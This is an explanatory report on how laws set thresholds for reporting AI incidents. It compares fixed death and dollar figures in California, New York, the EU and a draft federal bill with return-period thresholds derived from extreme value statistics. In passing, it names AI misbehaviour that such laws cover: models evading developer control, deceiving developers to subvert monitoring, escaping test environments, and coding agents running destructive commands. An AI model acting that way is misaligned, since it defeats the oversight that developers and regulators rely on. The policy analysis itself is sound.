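# Thresholds for classifying AI incidents as rare, severe events for reporting purposes

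## Reporting thresholds and return periods explained

An incident reporting system collects accounts of events that caused harm, or nearly did, and passes them to people who can act on them. Aviation, nuclear power, medicine and the railways have run such systems for decades, but AI incident reporting has only begun. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable ("frontier") models, impose reporting duties, and New York's RAISE Act follows in 2027. As of May 2026, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, knew of no other jurisdiction with a mandate specific to AI incidents. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count a 2023 Chinese regulation that requires companies to report illegal content to the government.

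Every mandatory reporting system needs a threshold that determines which events must be reported. Most thresholds name a kind or amount of harm. Flood engineers and insurers often describe an event's severity by its return period, the average time between events that bad. A reporting rule could do the same, classifying an AI incident as severe if harm of that size occurs, on average, only once in a set number of years. None of the laws above does this, and no other law is known to use return periods for AI incidents.

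### What a threshold settles

A reporting threshold determines whether an incident must be reported. It can also set the deadline, who receives the report, and the incident's label, if any, such as "serious" or "catastrophic".

In the EU and California, the reporting deadline can depend on the kind of harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the AI Act gives a company 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. In California, a frontier developer normally has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, but if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. In the EU, reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities,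 while reports on general-purpose models with "systemic risk" go to the EU's AI Office.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) classifies AI events on a scale that runs from incident through serious incident to disaster. Perset and Aranda (2024), who wrote the scale for the OECD in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set no numerical threshold for any level. Under their definition, a disaster disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope. They call seriousness "highly context-dependent" and leave each jurisdiction to define it. California, by contrast, defines its catastrophic category by fixed numbers of deaths and dollar amounts.

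The OECD's later reporting form keeps this looseness. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 items for a report, seven of them mandatory. The severity label is mandatory, but the figures for deaths, injuries, losses and people affected are optional, so a complete report could call an event a "serious incident" without containing anything a statistician could use to rank it by size.

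Loose or badly drawn thresholds also make it easier for companies to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study of American data-breach laws that exempted breaches of encrypted data. Companies did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole.

### Three uses for a report

Where the line should sit depends on what the reports are for, and emergency response, learning and statistics pull it to different places.

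For emergency response, speed matters more than completeness. An authority needs to hear of an event while it can still limit the damage, and it can handle only a few urgent reports at a time. These are reasons for a high threshold and a short first notice. Wei and Heim suggest requiring companies to report high-severity AI incidents in phases, with a quick initial report that lets officials decide whether to respond and a fuller account once the company has investigated.

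Learning from failures requires a much lower threshold, because most of the incidents engineers can learn from did no damage. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety events caused major harm, about 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. If AI resembles hospitals in this respect, which nobody has shown, a threshold set at deaths would exclude nearly all the useful incidents. If the threshold is too low, however, reviewers will receive more reports than they can handle.

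A third requirement, for statistics, is consistency. A count of reported incidents can rise because people report more, because they use AI more, or because each use has become more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues stress that raw counts mix all three. A threshold that changes from year to year adds a fourth possible explanation for the rise. Statistics don't require reports within 24 hours, but they do require every event above a known threshold to be recorded in the same way for many years.

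Wei and Heim add accountability, the use of reports to hold companies responsible, and observe that reporting systems rarely combine it with learning. People do not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. American aviation addressed this by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run the voluntary scheme for pilots and other staff. The scheme has received more than two million reports since 1975. The railways copied the design, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined.

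A single threshold will therefore rarely serve every purpose, and a regulator may want urgent reporting above a high threshold and routine reporting above a low one. The high threshold could be set by return period, such as once in 20 years, but estimating an event's return period requires a long record of smaller events, which regulators would need the low threshold to collect.

### Incident, hazard and near miss

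The two best-known collections of AI incidents define an incident differently. The OECD defines an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead" to the same harms. Near misses, which caused no harm, count as hazards. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the guide to its collection of cases from the news, still uses both definitions.

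The AI Incident Database, a public archive that volunteers and editors maintain, counts near misses as incidents. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that involves an AI system. The definition includes the word "alleged" because the database records public claims and does not rule on them. The database classifies harm that has yet to occur or come to light separately, as an "issue".

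Atherton and McGregor also define near harm as a case where the system helped start a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something outside the system stopped it. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is near harm, and the database can list it as an incident. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, that usually isn't near harm, because a built-in safeguard worked. The OECD's wording doesn't make this distinction. Both events could plausibly count as hazards, but neither would be an incident. From here on, "incident" has the OECD's narrower meaning, which requires actual harm, and near misses are referred to separately.

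Calculating a frequency requires a definition of a single event. The founders of the AI Incident Database had this in mind when they chose their terms. According to the slides for the database's *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), they rejected "accidents" and "failures" because those words leave out intended harm, and "hazards" and "threats" because they were "not event-y". In the database, a second news story or a later lawsuit adds a report to an existing incident instead of creating a new one. The OECD's phrase "series of events", however, lets many small harms add up to a single serious incident.

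The choice of what counts as one incident can greatly change the count. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 12 matching entries for 2025. A few of these entries covered many people, so the estimated number of harmful conversations was between 10,014 and 110,025. Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem whether harm from one model that is spread over many people or deployments is one incident or thousands.

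### Exceedances, return periods and return levels

USGS, the United States Geological Survey, gives the example of a river that reaches a height of 20 feet once in 100 years. Hydrologists call each rise above a stated level an exceedance. The rate of exceedance is the average number of exceedances per year, here 0.01. The return period is one divided by that rate, or 100 years. The return level is the height the river exceeds once, on average, in a given period, so the 100-year return level here is 20 feet. A higher level has a longer return period. The same terms apply to harm, with the level measured in deaths or money instead of feet.

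Hydrologists dislike the usual name for this event, the "100-year flood", because it misleads people into thinking such floods come on a schedule. The event has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, including the year after one has happened.

The chance of at least one such flood over a longer stretch takes three steps to work out. If the return period is T years, the chance of an exceedance in a given year is 1/T, and the chance of a year without one is 1 − 1/T. If the years are independent, the chance that n years in a row all pass without one is (1 − 1/T)^n. The chance of at least one exceedance is whatever remains:

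1 − (1 − 1/T)^n

The chance of at least one 100-year flood in 30 years is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. Over 100 years, it is about 63%.

| Return period | Chance in 1 year | At least once in 10 years | At least once in 30 years | At least once in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 65% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 100 years | 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 1,000 years | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

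A century has a 37% chance of no 100-year flood, about the same chance of exactly one, and a 26% chance of two or more. On the Danube at Passau in Germany, the gaps between 100-year floods from 1501 to 2013 ranged from 37 to 192 years. Similarly, two "once in 20 years" AI incidents in consecutive years would not by themselves prove that the estimate was wrong.

The formula treats each year as a single draw with a yes or no answer, which works for rare events but not for common ones. If harm above some level occurs twice a year, the return period is six months and 1/T is 2, which cannot be a probability. For events that can happen at any time, the formula is 1 − e^(−n/T), where e is about 2.718. It gives an 86% chance of at least one such harm in a year, and for the 100-year flood over a century it gives 63%, the same as the first formula. Both formulas assume a constant rate, which is doubtful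 for a technology whose use is growing fast.

### Whose hundred years?

A return period applies to a particular population. The 20-foot flood is a 100-year event for the town with that gauge. Among 100 such towns on unconnected rivers, an average of one town a year has its 100-year flood. Among 1,000 towns, the average is ten a year, so a national newspaper could accurately report one nearly every month even though such floods are rare in each town.

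For AI, the population might be one developer, all developers in a country, or the whole industry. Suppose there are 20 developers and each causes harm above a certain level once in 100 years on average. The industry would then average 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 exceedances a year, or one every five years. Suppose also that a rule classifies an incident as severe if harm that large occurs no more than once in 20 years. An incident at that level would qualify under its developer's rate of once in 100 years but not under the industry's rate of once in five, where only a larger harm would qualify. The industry average is the same even if the developers' failures are connected, for example because they all build on the same software, but the incidents would then tend to cluster in time.

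A rule that gives a number of years without naming the population is therefore incomplete, and a company would have an incentive to argue for whichever population keeps its incidents below the threshold. Mengesha and colleagues offer a template that would supply the missing information: "Among S that O, how many R per T?" S is whoever or whatever is at risk, O is what exposes them, R is the harmful event and T is the period. In their self-harm example, S is conversations between US users and chatbots, O is that the user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, R is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them, and T is a calendar year. They designed the template for tracking trends, but a legal threshold based on frequency would have to specify the same four things.

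### Fixing the severity or fixing the frequency

A rule that combines severity and rarity can fix only one of them. It can set a severity, such as a number of deaths, and accept however many reports result each year, or it can set a frequency and derive the severity from it. The US national flood insurance programme sets a frequency. According to USGS's *100-Year flood*, the federal government based the programme in the 1960s on the flood with a 1% chance of occurring in any year, as a "fair balance" between protecting the public and regulating too strictly. That probability is the same everywhere, but the corresponding water height differs from river to river.

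Two further approaches to AI incidents do not rest on the size of a single event's harm in this way, which leaves four rules to compare:

- A fixed-severity threshold covers any event whose harm passes a stated number, such as 50 deaths or 1 billion dollars.
- A return-period threshold covers any event whose harm is so large that its like comes, on average, no more than once in a stated number of years.
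- An event-type trigger requires a report of certain kinds of event, such as a model's use of deception to get round its developer's monitoring, whatever harm followed.
- A rate alarm requires a report when the frequency or severity of some harm departs from its usual level, even if no single case stands out.

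## Fixed numbers of deaths and dollars

American lawmakers who have quantified catastrophic AI harm have used fixed numbers. California and New York both set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than 1 billion dollars of damage. In October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill with the same figures. The EU's AI Act has no such number and mostly uses words such as "serious".

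### California's two definitions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, contains two definitions that work together. The numbers are in the first, "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property damage or losses of more than 1 billion dollars. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

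- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Deaths and serious injuries count together and must total more than 50, so 51 serious injuries with no deaths would pass the threshold. The harm must also involve one of the three things on the list. If a frontier model gave 60 people fatally bad medical advice, the deaths would probably not count, because careless advice is not listed.

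The second definition, "critical safety incident", determines what a developer must report. It has four parts, three of which require harm to have happened. The table compares them with the version that was before the legislature in July 2025.

| Limb | Harm required in the final law | July 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), or their modification or theft | Death or bodily injury | No harm required |
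| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | More than 50 people or 1 billion dollars | More than 100 people or 1 billion dollars |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property |
| A model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | None, but the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk | No harm or increased risk required |

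The figures of 50 people and 1 billion dollars therefore apply directly to one limb, and indirectly to the deception limb, which refers back to catastrophic risk. For stolen weights or loss of control, one injured person is enough. But if a model escaped its developer's control and caused 900 million dollars of damage without hurting anyone, none of the three harm limbs would cover it. The developer would have to report it only if the model had also used the kind of deception described in the fourth limb.

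The word "foreseeable" may leave another gap. A developer could argue that a disaster nobody could have foreseen was never a "catastrophic risk" under the definition, so no catastrophic risk materialized.

California's 15-day and 24-hour deadlines both start when the developer discovers the incident. A report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer does not have to estimate deaths or losses separately and may amend the report later.

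SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially, according to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. From January 2027, the office must also give the legislature and governor an anonymized annual summary.

### Why 50?

The bill's casualty figure fell from 100 to 50 late in its passage, while the dollar figure stayed the same. The casualty figure was still 100 in July 2025, when *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for that month's hearing, defended a high threshold on the grounds that "only the most dire situations are captured". It was 50 when the committee met again on September 11.

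In its second analysis of *SB 53* (2025), for the September hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the ways legislators had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. One was to count some critical safety incidents only if they "actually result in harm". Halving the casualty figure broadened the bill, so it did not belong on that list, and the committee gave no reason for the change when it discussed the definition.

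The committee did explain the list of dangerous conduct. Governor Gavin Newsom had convened a group of experts after vetoing SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, and the group advised legislators to focus on the risks that AI adds to those of older technologies such as search engines. The committee argued that everything on the list would once have required expert knowledge. This supports including bioweapons, but it doesn't help determine whether the threshold should be 20 people, 50 or 100.

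The lower casualty figure adds incidents that kill or seriously injure between 51 and 100 people, but the new harm requirements remove every theft of model weights in which nobody is hurt and every loss of control that causes only financial loss. The removed incidents are surely more common than the added ones, so the final law probably produces fewer reports than the July version would have.

### New York and the federal draft

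New York also lowered its casualty threshold from 100 people to 50. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes the earlier version, which defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least 1 billion dollars in damages. The amendment, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced this almost word for word with California's definition of catastrophic risk, including its four limbs. The original bill had a broader definition of "safety incident". In the text that the New York State Senate published, the term covered certain kinds of events that gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone had been hurt.

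Governor Kathy Hochul wanted the change so that New York's rules would match California's, giving the two states what she called a "unified benchmark". That is a sensible reason to share a number, but New York's choice of 50 is therefore not independent evidence that 50 is right.

The deadlines still differ. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the developer has 72 hours from when it determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has already opened its registration portal and that its attorney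 general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026. Illinois's SB 315, which The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes as similar but adding independent audits, also takes effect at the start of 2027.

Anthropic's draft, the AEGIS Act, instead uses the figures to limit when the government could block a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing a Politico report of October 16, 2026, the model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than 1 billion dollars in damages. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's evasion of its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model.

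The draft would also create a separate duty for developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and this federal rule would override state rules on such reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. If Congress passed the draft, the reporting duties in California and New York could disappear.

Its critics object to both the figures and the short list of dangers. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that the government could not act against a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people or cause less than a billion dollars of damage. It adds that the draft leaves out AI-powered fraud. The fraud objection applies less to California's law, which covers "theft by false pretense" by a model acting without meaningful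 human oversight, but only above the same threshold of 50 people or 1 billion dollars.

Anthropic replied that blocking a model is only one part of the draft. Its spokesperson told Reuters that developers would also have to test their models, disclose the findings and submit to independent evaluation. These duties would apply before anyone came to harm. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done. He also considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill.

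A high threshold is easier to justify for blocking a model than for reporting an incident. If the government wrongly blocks a model, the developer and its customers may lose a great deal, while an unnecessary report takes some staff time. Mother Jones' objection to the figures would be stronger against a reporting rule than against the draft's blocking provision, which it addressed.

### The EU's test in words

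Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four results:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

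A single death is therefore enough, whereas SB 53's casualty threshold is 51 deaths or serious injuries. The Act gives no number for the other results. Lawyers at DLA Piper (2025) note that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined, and that companies trying to build reporting procedures have criticized this.

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* sets deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days, depending on the kind of harm. The provider, the company that developed the system or put it on the market, must report once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, it must report once it suspects a link. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* also lists a 5-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of model weights.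 That deadline matches the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and does not appear in Article 73.

Article 73 of the Act was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but a later regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as employment and law enforcement, and August 2, 2028 for safety components in regulated products. Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so its reporting duty should have no practical effect before those dates, though this is an inference from how the provisions fit together. The postponement does not cover general-purpose models.

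The European Commission also does not appear to have published a final version of the guidance that might make the EU's terms more precise. The Act required the guidance by August 2, 2025. The Commission published a draft on September 26, in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), and took comments until November 7. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, expected the final version to apply from August 2026.

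| Rule | Threshold | Time to report | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 people or 1 billion dollars; lower for some events | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| AEGIS Act | More than 50 people or 1 billion dollars, for blocking a model | Separate duty to report to the Commerce Department | Draft |
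| EU AI Act, Article 73 | One death, or "serious" harm of other kinds | 2, 10 or 15 days | Probably no effect before December 2, 2027 |

### The case for a fixed number

The main advantage of a fixed number is that everyone can know it in advance. A developer's lawyers can write a procedure around "more than 50 people". The EU's definition has drawn complaints because it gives no number, so a company must decide for itself whether damage to property was "serious".

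A fixed number also needs no statistical model. To apply a return-period threshold, somebody must estimate how often AI causes harm of each size, and for the largest harms there may be few or no past events to estimate from. SB 53's thresholds apply regardless of how many such incidents have happened before.

After an incident, a court, a journalist or a rival company can check the number of deaths or the dollar losses against death certificates, hospital records and insurance claims. People who disagree about whether an incident killed more than 50 people can usually settle the question with this evidence, while two statisticians who disagree about whether it was a once-in-20-years event may both have reasonable models.

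Finally, the number is chosen by legislators, whom voters can remove. How many deaths make a catastrophe is a question of values, which data cannot settle. California's legislators changed the number from 100 to 50 in a public bill, and they can change it again the same way. Under a return-period threshold, they would choose a number of years, and the number of deaths would depend on someone else's estimate. Such a threshold could also stop counting disasters of a given size once they became common, whereas a fixed number would still count each one.

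The size of a harm is much easier to check than its cause, and SB 53 also requires the model to have "materially" contributed. After a large cyberattack, investigators might agree on the damage within months and still argue for years about how much the model contributed. This is no reason to prefer a return-period threshold, which would face the same dispute.

### Harm below the line

A threshold set at catastrophe excludes incidents that are severe but not catastrophic. An incident that killed 20 people or cost 300 million dollars would be among the worst in most industries, yet it would fall below both of SB 53's figures. Business Today lists the kinds of incident that had alarmed people by October 2026: agents probing online platforms, test models escaping from closed environments, criminals using AI for espionage, and coding agents running destructive commands on live data. None of these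 caused mass casualties or billions of dollars of damage, and neither did the breach of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

This matters most for learning, which depends on the smaller failures that a regulator told only of catastrophes would not see.

Legislators can deal with smaller harms outside a law on catastrophes, as New York has done for chatbots. According to The Paypers, the state already requires companies that offer AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation, and a further law will restrict chatbots' emotionally manipulative responses to minors from June 2027. As The Paypers describes them, these rules govern how chatbots behave but do not give the state a record of incidents.

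A better reply is that SB 53 also covers some incidents that fall below its large numerical thresholds. One injury is enough after a loss of control or a theft of model weights, and deception can qualify without any injury. This answers only part of the objection, because most purely financial harm is still left out.

The threshold also fits poorly with the legislature's stated purpose. In the findings at the start of SB 53, legislators wrote that timely reports should keep public authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A report that becomes due only after 51 people have died or been seriously injured comes too late to warn of that disaster, though it may help prevent the next one. Of the definition's four parts, only the one on deception can lead to a warning before anyone is hurt.

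### Deadlines and unknown totals

Someone has to count the harm before the reporting deadline, which is often impossible. Suppose a frontier model, acting on its own, attacks the payment software of several thousand businesses. The known losses are $300 million after 15 days, but $1.2 billion six months later, once the businesses have totalled their lost sales and repairs.

It is unclear when the developer's 15 days would begin. Under SB 53, they start when the developer discovers "the critical safety incident". The developer knew of the attack on the first day, but it could argue that no critical safety incident existed until the losses passed 1 billion dollars. Nobody knew they had passed that amount until months later, when a report would be useless for emergency response.

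The developer also makes the first estimate itself, and a low estimate delays the report. Wei and Heim's example of data-breach laws suggests that some companies will take advantage of this discretion. Legislators cut California's maximum civil penalty from 10 million dollars to 1 million while considering the bill. That amount is unlikely to deter a "large" frontier developer, since a company needs 500 million dollars in yearly revenue to be classified as one.

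New York's wording is better here because a developer must report once it knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. It could not wait for a final total if early evidence pointed to $1 billion, though it still could if the evidence pointed to $300 million. The EU avoids most of the problem after a death, because one suspected death is enough to require a report and the first report may be incomplete.

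California's 24-hour rule doesn't close the gap, because it applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. The right to amend a report doesn't close it either, because it helps only a developer that has decided to file one.

### Graduated scales

Other fields use several numbers instead of one. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, requires them to report major computer incidents. The Commission's Delegated Regulation 2024/1772 supplies the thresholds. An incident must affect critical services, and it then usually counts as major if it passes at least two of several tests. These include:

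- more than 10% of the clients who use the service, or more than 100,000 clients
- an incident longer than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime in a service that supports a critical function
- costs and losses above 100,000 euros
- effects in at least two EU member states.

The money threshold is several thousand times lower than California's. The percentage also adjusts to the firm's size, so a small bank must report an outage that a large one would not have to. A firm that cannot yet count its affected clients estimates the number from comparable periods. The first notice is due within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, long before anyone knows the total cost. A fuller report follows within 72 hours and a final one within a month.

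The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent body that grew out of the insurance industry, grades cyber events after they happen. It uses five categories, based on the estimated financial cost to the UK and how widely the event affects organizations. In October 2025 it placed the attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in Category 3, with an estimated cost of 1.9 billion pounds and more than 5,000 affected organizations. The announcement came about seven weeks after the attack became public, and the centre still gave a range of 1.6 to 2.1 billion pounds. A 15-day deadline would have expired more than a month earlier. The centre can take this long because its scale is for classification and imposes no duty to report.

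A graduated rule for AI could combine DORA's early notice with California's fixed figures. The following numbers are illustrative, and no legislature has proposed them.

| Harm from one incident | First report due |
|---|---|
| At least 1 person killed or seriously injured, or 1 million dollars | 15 days |
| More than 10 people, or 100 million dollars | 72 hours |
| More than 50 people, or 1 billion dollars | 24 hours |

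In the payment-software example, the developer would have had to report within 72 hours of learning that losses had passed 100 million dollars, and would then have revised the report as the total rose. Under this rule, an early underestimate would usually delay the report by days instead of preventing it. The middle tier would also cover the incident with 20 deaths, which falls below SB 53's casualty figure.

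Tiers would produce more reports and give legislators more numbers to justify. California never explained why it chose 50, and a three-tier rule would need six such figures. Tiers also do little to capture harm spread thinly over many people. If a chatbot contributes to one injury in each of 60 separate conversations, a rule that treats them as 60 incidents would put each in the lowest tier.

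## Thresholds set by return period

A return-period threshold would replace the six figures of a three-tier rule with a single number of years.

Nobody appears to have proposed a return-period threshold for reporting AI incidents, but return periods are well established in other fields. Hydrologists and insurers use them routinely, and France and Australia have both used them to decide which disasters qualify for help.

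### From a loss record to a threshold

The rule would have five steps:

1. The legislature chooses a measure of severity, such as dollars lost, and a population, such as all frontier developers in the United States. It also chooses the return period, T.
2. The regulator records every incident whose severity is above a base level, u. The base level has to be low enough that several incidents pass it each year. Their average number per year is λ.
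3. A statistician subtracts u from each recorded loss to get its excess, and fits a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses. The fit gives a scale, σ, which reflects the size of a typical excess, and a shape parameter, ξ, which describes how heavy the tail is.
4. The statistician uses these numbers to calculate the return level, x_T.
5. The regulator publishes x_T, and developers must report any incident that exceeds it.

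Statisticians call this method "peaks over threshold". The formula for step 4 is:

x_T = u + (σ/ξ)[(λT)^ξ − 1]

Under a fitted generalized Pareto distribution, the chance that a recorded loss exceeds a larger amount x is (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ). Multiplying this chance by λ gives the average number of losses above x each year. The return level is the x at which that number equals 1/T, and solving for x gives the return level formula. *Extreme Value Statistics for Analysing Simulated Environmental Extremes* (2023) uses the same formula for environmental data, with λ written as the number of observations per year times the chance that one of them exceeds u.

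Developers would never need to do this calculation. They would compare their losses with a published dollar figure, much like California's $1 billion. This partly answers the complaint that nobody can know a return-period threshold in advance. A developer that cannot yet total its losses would have the same trouble as it would under a fixed threshold.

### Why the generalized Pareto distribution?

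A regulator with five years of records cannot find the 20-year loss by counting, because a loss that large has probably not happened yet. Someone has to estimate it by extending a curve beyond the recorded losses, and different curves that fit the same records can give very different estimates.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with very large or very small observations, narrows the choice. The central limit theorem states that, under fairly mild conditions, the sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, from the 1970s, is a similar result for extremes. *Pareto models for risk management* (Charpentier and Flachaire, 2019) explains that, for most heavy-tailed distributions, the excesses above a base level approach a generalized Pareto distribution as that level rises. The statistician therefore needs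 to know only the scale and shape of the tail, not the distribution of all AI losses.

The shape parameter, ξ, determines which of three kinds of tail the loss distribution has. If ξ is negative, losses have an upper limit. If ξ is zero, the chance of exceeding a given loss falls exponentially as the loss grows. If ξ is positive, that chance falls much more slowly, as a power of the loss. The average loss is infinite if ξ is 1 or more.

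An older method, block maxima, keeps only the largest loss of each year, so a year with six large incidents contributes one number instead of six.

The theorem describes what happens as u rises without limit, but it doesn't specify how high u must be in practice. Charpentier and Flachaire warn that real distributions may follow a strict Pareto curve only very far into the tail, perhaps above the 99.9% point. A regulator that set its base level there would record one incident in a thousand and have almost no data to fit. The theorem also doesn't apply to every distribution. *Functional Peaks-over-threshold Analysis* (2020) describes its conditions as "broadly but not universally satisfied".

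### An invented loss record

Suppose a regulator has recorded every AI incident in its country that cost more than 10 million dollars. In this invented example, there are 6 such incidents a year on average, the fitted scale is 20 million dollars, and the shape parameter is 0.8. The legislature has chosen a return period of ten years.

In ten years the regulator would expect 6 × 10 = 60 recorded incidents, so the ten-year level is the loss that one in 60 of them exceeds. 60^0.8 is about 26.46. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by $20 million/0.8, or $25 million, gives about $636 million. Adding the base level of $10 million gives a threshold of about $646 million.

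The calculation can also convert a loss into a return period. For a loss of 1 billion dollars, 1 + 0.8 × 990/20 is 40.6, and 40.6^(1/0.8) is about 102.5. About one recorded incident in 102 would cost more than 1 billion dollars, or one every 17 years at 6 incidents a year.

If the shape parameter were 0.5 instead, the ten-year level would be about 280 million dollars, and a billion-dollar loss would have a return period of about 110 years. The table compares the two cases.

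| Return period | Return level if ξ = 0.5 | Return level if ξ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $39 million | $45 million |
| 1 year | $68 million | $90 million |
| 10 years | $280 million | $646 million |
| 20 years | $408 million | $1.14 billion |
| 100 years | $950 million | $4.16 billion |
| 200 years | $1.36 billion | $7.25 billion |

The six-month levels are close because losses of that size are common in the record, whatever the value of the shape parameter ξ. The 200-year levels differ by a factor of five, so the rule's usefulness for rare events depends on how precisely ξ can be estimated from the record.

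The choice of base level should have little effect on the calculated threshold. If the regulator raised the base level from 10 million to 50 million dollars with ξ at 0.8, it would record about 1.8 incidents a year and the scale would rise to 52 million, but the ten-year level would still be 646 million. This stability is a property of the generalized Pareto distribution, so statisticians can use it to check real data. If the calculated threshold shifts a lot when they raise the base level, the original base level was probably too low, or there are too few incidents for a reliable fit.

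### The case for fixing the frequency

The best argument for a return period is that it applies one standard of rarity to different kinds of harm. California and New York both use thresholds of 50 casualties and 1 billion dollars in losses, but neither law shows that the two are equally rare. Suppose the regulator keeps a second invented record, of people killed or seriously injured, with a base level of 2 people, 2 incidents a year, a scale of 3 people and a shape parameter of 0.5. The ten-year level would be about 23 people. An incident with 50 casualties would happen about once in 40 years, compared with once in 17 years for a billion-dollar loss when ξ is 0.8. On these numbers, California's law would require a much rarer event for casualties than for financial losses. A ten-year rule would set the thresholds at about 23 people and 646 million dollars, without requiring the regulator to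 convert casualties into dollars.

Statisticians already use the same tools for economic losses and deaths. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) fits one kind of tail model to both and finds that both are heavy-tailed, deaths more so, though the expected number of deaths is still finite. But each kind of harm needs its own record, and two thresholds with 10-year return periods would together produce up to two reports a decade instead of one. To get one report a decade overall, the legislature would need to set each return period at about 20 years, unless the same incidents tended to pass both thresholds.

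The second advantage is that the legislature can choose roughly how many reports the regulator will receive. If the regulator has enough staff to investigate two major incidents a year, the legislature can set the return period at six months. In the invented loss record, the threshold would then be about 39 or 45 million dollars. A legislature that picks a dollar figure directly doesn't know how many reports to expect.

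The number of reports is predictable only on average. An office that receives three "ten-year" reports in a decade may simply have been unlucky, since *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) puts the chance of exactly three at about 6%. A short return period is better for planning staffing levels, because random variation is smaller relative to the total when there are more reports.

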